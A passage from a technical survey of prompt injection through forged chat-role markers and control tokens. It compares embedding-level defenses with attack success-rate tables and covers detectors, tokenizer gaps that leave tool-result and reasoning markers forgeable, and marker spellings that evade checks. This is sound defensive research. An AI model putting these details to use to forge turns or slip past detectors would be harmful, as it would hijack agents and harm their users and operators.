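Where the markers have reserved ids, the model receives different input for real and forged turns, so any remaining confusion comes from what it has learned. Forged user turns made of ordinary tokens still usually succeeded in Yang and colleagues' tests with a plain task message, but Edelman and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B learned to tell real turns from forged ones.

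### A theorem about all shared embeddings

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make a much broader claim in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They argue that no model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way can perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something outside its learned behaviour keeps the two apart.

Their proof concerns control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Let $s$ be the trusted text, $u$ the untrusted text and $Y$ the model's probabilities for its possible actions, with $\Pi$ keeping only the control decisions. The model has "semantic-faithful control" if, for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning,

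$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\, Y(s, u) = \Pi\, Y(s, u')$$

For example, a request should get the same decision with or without a meaningless string of characters at the end.

This is a reasonable goal, but it isn't the same as preventing prompt injection. A model would meet the definition if it obeyed every injected instruction, regardless of encoding. It could also violate the definition without ever obeying one, by refusing a harmless request because of a spelling mistake.

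The proof has three parts. One concerns how well anything could identify the source of a piece of text from its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, for example, at least 5% of the guesses will be wrong. Pant and colleagues point out that words such as "the" have the same input vector in both kinds of text. That is true, but a model also has the surrounding tokens, including any genuine markers. For the later layers, which do take the context into account, they assume that the distributions overlap. They support this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's activations on system prompts and on user messages, but the texts differed in content as well as in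 source, and their measure of distance can't establish whether two distributions overlap.

The next part of the proof, that attention lets untrusted text influence the computations behind control decisions, is sound. The last part starts from the fact that training covers only finitely many ways of writing a request. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, which is also true of most other things a model learns. But the proof's conclusion, that the model's decisions must differ on some untrained version, doesn't follow, because a model can generalise correctly to inputs it never trained on.

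In their own behavioural test, they tried five kinds of injection on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models refused the harmful request every time, although the length and wording of their replies changed.

The paper also addresses the objection that models already have role signals. According to the paper, position indicates where a token is but not who wrote it, and anyone can forge a segment marker because markers belong to the same vocabulary as other tokens. The point about markers holds for many deployed systems, since all 256 tokenizers that Yang and colleagues examined turn a marker's name into its reserved id by default. But the software around the model sets that default, and changing it makes real markers unforgeable without changing the network. The theorem also doesn't apply when a separate program decides which tool calls to allow.

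Pant and colleagues exempt models with a source label that outsiders can't write and attention can't alter. But their last argument applies to those models too, because a model still has to learn what to do with the label.

### Adding a role vector to every token

If ordinary encoding already removes the ambiguity, a label on every token may seem unnecessary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give a practical reason for one: a role marker occupies only a few positions, so its influence may fade over a long document. Their design has a second small table $S$, with one learned vector for each role. The input vector at position $t$ becomes

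$$e_t = E[x_t] + S[h_t]$$

where $h_t$ is the role, one of system, user, data or output. The software sets $h_t$ from its own record of where each text came from. In the example with the pasted log, positions 11 and 12 would have the output label in the real exchange and the user label in the pasted message, so the inputs would differ even though all fourteen ids are the same. Wang and colleagues' gap in the position ids could do the same.

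Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, then on a version that also contained injected instructions for the model to ignore. The table shows how often the model resisted an injection in the data:

| Training and test | Text labels only (%) | Reserved delimiters (%) | Segment embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary data, average of four attacks | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
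| ordinary data, forged reply and new instruction | 4.8 | 7.2 | 40.4 |
| data with injections, average of four attacks | 92.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| data with injections, average of four new variants | 80.5 | 82.9 | 90.3 |

The attack in the second row is the closest to a forged turn. Every token of the forgery had the data label, but the model obeyed it about 60% of the time. Ordinary training examples rarely require a model to ignore an instruction because of its label. After training on injections, the model resisted this attack every time, both with segment embeddings and with delimiters alone. The label helped more on the new variants, which put the injected text at both ends of the data. General helpfulness hardly changed, with every version scoring 72% to 74% on AlpacaEval.

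The experiments used single-turn conversations and models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also report that the method offers only limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

### Rotating the vectors of untrusted text

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the input vectors without learning anything new. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the software takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

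$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. All tokens get the same rotation, so what the model learns about the data version of a common word can carry over to rare words. In a test of eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

An existing model needs fine-tuning to use the rotated vectors. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instructions. Each run took at most two to three hours on eight H100 chips. They then scored each model on whether it followed an unrelated instruction when it appeared among the instructions but not when it appeared in the data. Models with the rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models with reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which part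 was data.

The effect on attacks was less even:

| Model | Test | Delimiters and prompt (%) | Segment embeddings (%) | Rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | injections in text | 13.6 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StruQ attacks | 43.3 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | injections in text | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ attacks | 33.4 | 50.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | StruQ attacks | 45.3 | 44.2 | 31.4 |

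These are the attackers' success rates, averaged over three runs. None of the training data contained attacks, so the improvements come from the changed vectors. To test this directly, Zverev and colleagues restored the ordinary instruction vectors of the injected words in a rotation-trained model. The model then obeyed the injected words nearly twice as often.

Segment embeddings did much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' own tests. The last row uses the same base model as those tests, with a similar dataset and set of attacks, but the label reduced the attacks' success by only about one point. Zverev and colleagues' comparison model also had a prompt explaining which text was data, so adding the label may have helped less.

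A further explanation is that the signal from a learned vector added once at the input can apparently be lost in later layers. With both the rotation and segment embeddings, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the input. In later layers, its accuracy remained highest with the rotation but fell to about the level of an ordinary model with segment embeddings.

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, as an example of the separation their theorem requires. Outsiders can't undo the rotation as long as the software labels all external text as data. But the rotation happens only once, at the input, and attention then combines instructions and data as usual.

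### An outside test of both designs

Yang and colleagues tested published versions of both designs, along with an ordinary model trained in the same way from the same base model. They encoded the forged markers first as reserved ids and then as ordinary tokens:

| Model | Encoding of forged markers | Injection without markers (%) | Forged user turn (%) | Forged system turn (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
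|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | reserved ids | 7.4 | 61.1 | 98.0 | 86.1 |
| ordinary | ordinary tokens | 7.4 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 86.1 |
| segment embeddings | reserved ids | 15.5 | 26.0 | 20.6 | 85.1 |
| segment embeddings | ordinary tokens | 15.5 | 2.0 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| rotation | reserved ids | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.7 |
| rotation | ordinary tokens | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 |

The rotation stopped practically every attack, but accuracy on the ordinary task was 11.4 points lower. Zverev and colleagues had found only minor differences in usefulness for most models, so the loss in performance seems to depend on the task.

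The model with segment embeddings obeyed forged system turns 63% of the time when their markers were ordinary tokens, three times as often as when the markers were real. The same happened in Yang and colleagues' other tests, probably because a real marker moves the instruction out of the turn that the model answers. The label on the text was presumably the same with either kind of marker.

### Repeating the signal in every layer

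If a label fades on its way through the network, the obvious remedy is to add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer its own small table of role vectors. Before layer $j$ processes the state $x_{ij}$ of token $i$, the software adds the vector for that token's privilege level $k_i$:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

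It does so again after the last layer. Kariyappa and Suh compare this to position signals, which early models added only at the input and many newer models apply in every layer.

The experiments used three base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained first on ordinary instructions and then on examples with injected ones. In the tests, an attacker used the model's gradients to search for text that would make it obey an injection. These attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often than with earlier defenses, and the models' usefulness didn't fall significantly. The experiments put system and user instructions on the same level, so they are evidence about separating instructions from data but not about separating system instructions from user instructions.

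### Two sets of tokens

A more thorough approach would give trusted and untrusted text separate tokens. If the vocabulary has $V$ entries, the software could use id $x$ for a word in the developer's instructions and $x + V$ for the same word in a web page. The model would learn a separate input vector for each id, and outsiders could not produce a trusted id.

Zverev and colleagues considered learning separate vectors like this and rejected it as impractical. It doubles the size of the input table, and training it would take a lot of text with a known role for every token, which ordinary web data doesn't provide. Undertrained tokens could also be a problem here. If each untrusted vector began as a copy of the trusted one, the two vectors for a word that rarely appeared in later training could stay nearly identical.

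For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, the designs would add very different amounts to the model:

| Design | Where the signal enters | Extra trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| rotation | input | none |
| segment embeddings, four roles | input | 16,384 |
| role vectors in every layer, three levels | every layer and after the last | 405,504 |
| separate vectors for every token | input | about 525 million |

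### Labels that come from the markers themselves

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) combines segment embeddings with reserved delimiters. It ranks five sources: the platform's rules (level 0), the developer's system prompt, the user's settings, the user's message and tool output (level 4).

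They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 prompts to recognise the new delimiters and labels. A further 8,700 or so pairs of replies then taught it the ranking, mostly by contrasting a reply that followed the higher-ranking instruction with one that followed the lower. For a conflict between a higher level $i$ and a lower level $j$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta(i,j)\big), \qquad \delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

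Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\Delta r$ is how much training has increased the model's preference for the correct reply. The margin $\delta$ is larger for more serious violations, so they require a larger increase. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\delta$ is 4.8 when tool output overrides the platform's rules and 0.3 when tool output overrides the user's message. A simpler version drops the factor $(4-i)$, so the margin depends only on the distance between the levels.

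| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no margin | 81.4 | 12.0 |
| margin from distance only | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| margin from distance only, no segment embeddings | 67.7 | 57.6 |
| full margin | 83.8 | 5.7 |

Without the segment embeddings, the model resolved slightly fewer conflicts and refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Bolliger and Jäger think it refused by default because it could recognise structured text but not connect it to a level. They trained each version once, on one base model, and removed the embeddings only with the simpler margin.

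In their system, the software works out each token's label by reading the delimiters in the sequence. The labels therefore add no new information, so the large effect of the embeddings must come from making existing information easier for the model to use. If external text could contain the reserved delimiters, forged text would get the label of the role it imitated. To make labels unforgeable, the software would need to use its own record of who supplied the text.

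### Why a reliable label is not enough

*LTBD* (2026), which trains only four new delimiter vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, argues that separating instructions from data in the input doesn't ensure that a model will respect the boundary. In Wu and colleagues' work, for example, the model often obeyed forged replies even though they were labeled as data. All of these designs therefore require training the model to respect the boundary, and what it learns can fail on new attacks.

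Each attention head also blends information from trusted and untrusted text into a single vector. Even if the software adds a role label in every layer, the label on a token in the model's reply shows only that the token belongs to the reply, not whether it carries information from a web page. Blocking attention to untrusted text would prevent this mixing, but then the model couldn't summarise the page.

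Firm guarantees are easier to give for a model's actions than for the text it writes. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), the system's design makes it impossible for untrusted text to authorise an action. There is no such guarantee for the model's text. The model resisted 94% of injected instructions, up from 27%, and followed the rest.

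## How to detect control tokens in the wrong place at inference time

A server can check for misplaced control tokens when it encodes the text, when it has the full sequence of token ids, while the model processes that sequence, and while the model writes its reply. The early checks are exact and take little compute, but they find only actual control tokens. Checks on the model's activations can also flag a turn imitated in ordinary words, though they raise many more false alarms.

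### Reserved ids that come from content

Before the template joins the messages, the server can identify which text came from a user, a web page or a tool. None of that text should produce a reserved id when encoded, so a reserved id there indicates either a fault or a forged control token.

Tokenizer libraries handle a control token's name differently. OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error by default. Hugging Face's library converts the name into the reserved id, unless the `split_special_tokens` option, documented in *Tokenizer*, is turned on to encode the name as ordinary text. Willison notes that the option dates from August 2023, but it is still off by default.

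Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes a design in which the code inserts control ids directly and encodes each message separately, so the markers have no written form that the tokenizer could match. A tokenizer in PyTorch's documentation encodes text with special-token matching turned off. On these systems, a check for reserved ids in content should never find anything, so an operator who wants to detect attempted forgeries also has to search the text for marker names.

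### A census of 400 chat models

The Hugging Face option splits only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. To measure what it misses, Zhan and colleagues took the site's 400 most downloaded text-generation models that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. They encoded the name of every added token with the option off and on. If both gave the same single id, the option had no effect on that token. They also checked that writing the name inside a message could put the id into the prompt.

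The 400 models share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, which cover 255 of the models, the option leaves between 1 and 19 tool-protocol tokens intact, with a median of 4. This group includes the markers around tool calls, tool results and written reasoning. Some examples:

| Model | Added tokens left intact | Tool and reasoning markers among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
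| GLM-4.5 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0 |

Only four of the 400 models leave a role marker intact, so the option protects system, user and assistant turns in almost all of them. The gap matters because agents receive much of their untrusted text as tool results, and forged blocks made only of these tokens measurably change what models do. The census covers published configurations and doesn't measure how many servers turn the option on.

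Zhan and colleagues' encoder closes the gap by removing the name-matching step for untrusted text, whatever the configuration declares. They warn that calling the library's BPE code directly, a tempting shortcut, fails without an error message. The shortcut drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for an emoji. But it appears to work on the names of control tokens, which a developer would probably use as test strings.

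The encoder gives the same ids as the standard one on any text that contains no control token's name. With the tokenizers of three models, it changed nothing in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo or 17 from InjecAgent. A server can therefore encode content with both encoders and compare the results. If the two sequences differ, the content contains the name of a control token. This check needs no threshold, but it doesn't show why the name is there.

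This check also misses forged markers whose spelling produces no reserved id, as would any check for control tokens. Zhan and colleagues tested between 115 and 133 such spellings per model. With the encoder in place, the best of them succeeded in 92.2% of direct-harm cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 72.6% on Seed-OSS-36B. Without the encoder, the best attack succeeded in 98.0% and 84.8% of cases, respectively.

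### Checking the order of the ids

A check on the complete sequence can find faults that have nothing to do with content, such as a template that leaves out a marker or adds it twice. For a simple ChatML-style format with only user and assistant turns, a short state machine is enough. It uses Qwen's ids, where 872 and 77091 are the two role names and 198 is a line break:

```
state = START
for each position t with id x:
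    if   state is START   and x is 151644:           state = ROLE
    elif state is ROLE    and x is 872 or 77091:     state = BREAK
    elif state is BREAK   and x is 198:              state = CONTENT
    elif state is CONTENT and x is 151645:           state = END
    elif state is CONTENT and x is not reserved:     state = CONTENT
    elif state is END     and x is 198:              state = START
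    else: reject at position t
accept if state is START
```

The valid sequence below is the fourteen-token exchange between "Hello assistant" and "Hello user". The invalid one is a user message with the line of code that prints the end-of-document marker, in the encoding that turns the marker's name into the real token:

| Position | Valid id | State afterwards | Invalid id | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
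| 1 | 151644 | ROLE | 151644 | ROLE |
| 2 | 872 | BREAK | 872 | BREAK |
| 3 | 198 | CONTENT | 198 | CONTENT |
| 4 | 9707 | CONTENT | 1350 | CONTENT |
| 5 | 17847 | CONTENT | 445 | CONTENT |
| 6 | 151645 | END | 151643 | rejected |
| 7 | 198 | START | | |

The other seven ids of the valid sequence pass through the same states and end in START. A prompt for generating a reply ends just after an assistant header, so a working version would also accept that ending. It would also need extra states for Qwen3's reasoning and tool markers, which belong inside turns.

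The state machine accepts the pasted chat log, because a single user message can produce the same fourteen ids as the real exchange. To catch it, the server has to record a source $s_t$ for each token while it encodes the messages. The source is the template, the model or outside content. With $R$ as the set of reserved ids, the misplaced tokens are

$$A = \{\, t : x_t \in R \ \text{and}\ s_t = \text{content} \,\}$$

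For the pasted log, $A$ contains positions 6 and 8, the markers that close the first turn and open the second. In the real exchange, $A$ is empty because the template supplied both markers. The model needs its own label because it legitimately produces some reserved tokens, such as the one that closes its turn. The server can't infer the sources from the markers afterwards, because it would then count a forged turn as genuine.

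*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (November 2026) tests deterministic checks of source records and role markers. The source-record check flagged all 60 forged records and none of 60 harmless ones, and the role-marker check did equally well. Perfect scores are expected when a check compares its input with a fixed register or pattern. Even with no false alarms on 60 harmless records, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%, and it could be higher on text that quotes markers.

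Some misplaced tokens cause failures before the model runs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222*, vLLM versions from 0.6.1 up to 0.20.0 treated the written names of image and video placeholders as the real tokens. If the request had no image attached, the software looked for the image's dimensions in an empty list and crashed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) reports that the crash was reproduced with Qwen2.5-VL. A sequence check could prevent this crash by confirming that every placeholder has a matching file.

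### GlitchProber and undertrained tokens

*GlitchProber* (2024) is an early method that detects glitch tokens from a model's activations. It tests a sample of the vocabulary and records each token's attention patterns and feed-forward layer activity. It then compresses these measurements to a few numbers and trains a classifier on them to screen the remaining tokens. GlitchProber took 40% less time than existing methods and was more accurate. It also repairs glitch tokens by adjusting activations in the middle layers while the model runs.

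The screening targets tokens that a model handles badly in any position, so it would miss a well-trained role marker in the middle of a sentence. Later projects, such as GlitchQuiz and Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch, use test questions instead of activations to find the tokens in advance, so a lookup of known ids is enough at inference time.

### Comparing the parser's role with the probe's

For misplaced or imitated turns, the more relevant proposal is in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The serving software knows the role of each passage, and a role probe estimates the role that the model's activations indicate. A disagreement could be a warning sign, though the paper leaves open whether this works as a detector. One simple score for a passage $S$ with true role $r_S$ would be

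$$M(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \; \sum_{r \succ r_S} P(r \mid h_t)$$

where the inner sum covers the roles with more authority than $r_S$. For a web page, $M$ is then the average probability that the probe assigns to roles such as system and user. Unlike a check on ids, this could respond to a forged turn in any spelling.

The paper's experiments suggest that false alarms would be a problem. In harmless conversations, user messages inside tool markers still registered mostly as user text. The detector would probably flag a support ticket or a saved chat in a tool result for the same reason. If it flagged disagreements in either direction, it would also flag gpt-oss-20b's genuine system prompt at token 100, which hardly registered as system text.

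Gupta and Tembey ran the nearest thing to a test. They compared five internal signals on 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones per model, and for the role probe they used the system score of the injected text. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt:

| Detector | What it reads | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B |
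|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | state at the prompt's last token | 0.793 | 0.935 |
| Attention Tracker | attention moving away from the user's task | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | state just before the reply | 0.836 | 0.683 |
| J-Lens | concepts the model could soon put into words | 0.811 | 0.711 |
| role probe | system score of the injected text | 0.707 | 0.770 |

No method is best on both models, and the role probe comes last on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds, so they report no false-alarm rates. As a rough estimate, if the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.770 would catch about 10% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even an AUC of 0.935 would catch only about 43% at that rate.

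A detector's performance also depends on what it is trained to predict. On Gemma, PIShield distinguished injections from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.980 when the model ignored the injection, but only 0.821 when the model obeyed it. PIShield's training labels mark whether an injection is present, and obvious injections are probably easier both to detect and to ignore.

None of this tests the comparison that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* proposes. A proper test would compute the disagreement for real tool results, including plenty of saved chats and documentation, and report how many forgeries the comparison detects at a fixed false-alarm rate.

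### False alarms in detectors tested in 2026

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, note that Anthropic runs activation probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products. They studied what such probes learn from the usual training data, where the harmless examples are other moments from attacked conversations. A classifier that used only seven numbers about text length and position in the conversation, with no access to the model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

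The researchers then built harmless cases that match each attack more closely. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's format. They added both to the training data, along with some plain-text attacks and other moments from clean runs. The table shows the share that each probe flagged at its default threshold, as a median over six open models:

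| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications (%) | Retrained probe, familiar applications (%) | Standard probe, new applications (%) | Retrained probe, new applications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Retraining removed most of the probe's false alarms, but it also made the probe miss many more plain-text attacks in unfamiliar applications. The test most relevant to role markers put harmless notices after a "TODO" label or an imitation system marker. The retrained probe still flagged 49% of these notices in familiar applications and 21% in unfamiliar ones. In many cases it was evidently reacting to the label itself, perhaps because its training data included those labels only in attacks.

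Detectors that read only the text have similar trouble. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the classifier PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from software projects' README files, but only 5.6% once the formatting code was removed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Labeling text as a tool result cut false alarms on one set of clean tool outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%, so provenance can help even a detector that works by guessing. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, neither PIGuard nor ProtectAI v2, another detector, caught more than 15% of the injections in a matched test set, even after such formatting changes.

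In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), 30% of the false alarms examined were technical instructions, and another 26% were discussions of security or software platforms. People quote control tokens for good reasons in both kinds of text.

### Markers in the model's output

The parser that reads a model's reply is usually a state machine. vLLM's *harmony_utils*, part of its support for gpt-oss, gets the list of tokens that end an assistant action from the code that defines the format, and generation stops when one of them appears. If the model produces a control token that the format doesn't allow at that point, the parser raises an error. In *HarmonyError*, a vLLM forum thread, this happened after the parser had finished one message and expected token 200006, which starts the next, but the model produced 200002, which ends a finished answer.

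Such errors are informative, but they do little to help a user whose request fails. In *Strip duplicate channel markers from message headers*, bbrowning reports that gpt-oss models occasionally write an extra marker in a message's header during long conversations, and proposes that the parser keep the first marker and drop the others. eous (2026) describes a case where a stray marker and the word "commentary" were attached to the tool name "bash", so the software read the wrong name. The proposed fix cuts off the marker and everything after it. A vLLM parser for the same models keeps the ids of the unfinished message for error recovery.

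Constrained decoding prevents the stray token instead. At each step, the software looks up the set $A_s$ of tokens that the format allows in the current state $s$ and sets the probability of every other token to zero:

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in A_s} p(y)} \ \text{ for } x \in A_s, \qquad m = \sum_{x \notin A_s} p(x)$$

The number $m$ is the probability removed by the constraint. It is worth recording because the reply will look correct even when the model was close to breaking the format. For example, a model that has finished its answer might give a probability of 0.6 to a marker that opens a new turn, 0.1 to the marker that closes its own, and 0.3 to ordinary words. Forbidding the opening marker raises the closing marker to 0.25 and ordinary words to 0.75. The format is now valid, but the model will probably keep writing past the end of its answer. Ending the reply would be better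 here than forbidding the token.

Checking the output reveals little about forged turns in the input, because a model that obeys a forged turn may respond with a well-formed tool call. Stop rules based on token IDs also miss markers that the model spells out in subwords, while rules based on text would cut off an answer that explains a chat template.

### A base-rate example

Forged turns are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate can swamp the real alarms. If a fraction $\pi$ of tool outputs contain a forged turn, and a detector catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its alarms that are real is

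$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take a million tool outputs, 100 of them with a forged turn, and a probe that catches 95% with 1% false alarms. It flags 95 forgeries and 9,999 harmless texts. Now suppose that 90 of the forgeries contain an actual marker name, and that one in 5,000 harmless texts quotes one. Searching for names then gives 90 real alarms and 200 false ones. All these numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the two checks and a combination of both:

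| Check | Forgeries caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe on everything | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| marker name in content | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| name, then probe with 1% false alarms | 86 | 2 | 98% |
| name, then probe with 49% false alarms | 86 | 98 | 47% |

The last row is the more realistic of the two combinations because a false-alarm rate measured on all traffic doesn't apply to the few texts that quote markers, which look most like attacks. The 49% comes from Kale and Vishwanath's tests of harmless notices placed after imitation labels, the closest available equivalent to those texts.

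Kale and Vishwanath made a similar calculation with their measured rates, assuming that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million outputs in familiar applications to a slower second check, and the retrained probe sent 74,000. If each check takes one second, that is about 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 for the retrained one. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the retrained probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, it caught 82%.

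### When the text has a good reason to contain a marker

Programming tutorials, bug reports and the source code of chat templates can contain the names of control tokens. A coding agent may have to read such a file, edit it and write those names back unchanged.

Refusing the text, as tiktoken does by default, prevents any confusion but makes these files unusable. It also lets anyone who can edit a page stop an agent from reading it by adding a single marker name. Refusal makes more sense for short fields that should never contain markup, such as a username.

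Deleting the token's name, as StruQ's filter does, lets the agent continue but changes the text. The model can't copy the line of code correctly because the filter has already removed part of it, and no later step can restore that part.

Re-encoding the token's name as subwords keeps every character and is the best default for content. Zhan and colleagues tested their encoder on 57 harmless AgentDojo tasks, and agents completed 69.0% with it and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, but the test was too small to detect a loss much smaller than 14 points. The model can still obey a forged turn encoded as ordinary text, so re-encoding doesn't replace limits on what the agent may do.

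Logging adds little overhead and can be combined with any of these methods. The log has to include token ids, because the text looks the same whether it was encoded as a control token or as ordinary tokens. It also has to include the source of each passage, because an alarm from a page of template documentation is probably harmless, while the same alarm from a calendar invitation is worth investigating.

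Software can repair a fault when the intended form is obvious. A server can safely remove a second start token that its own software added. Removing a duplicate marker from a reply's header is nearly as safe, but correcting a tool's name means guessing the intended action. If that action could delete a file or send a payment, the software should discard the call and have the model generate it again.
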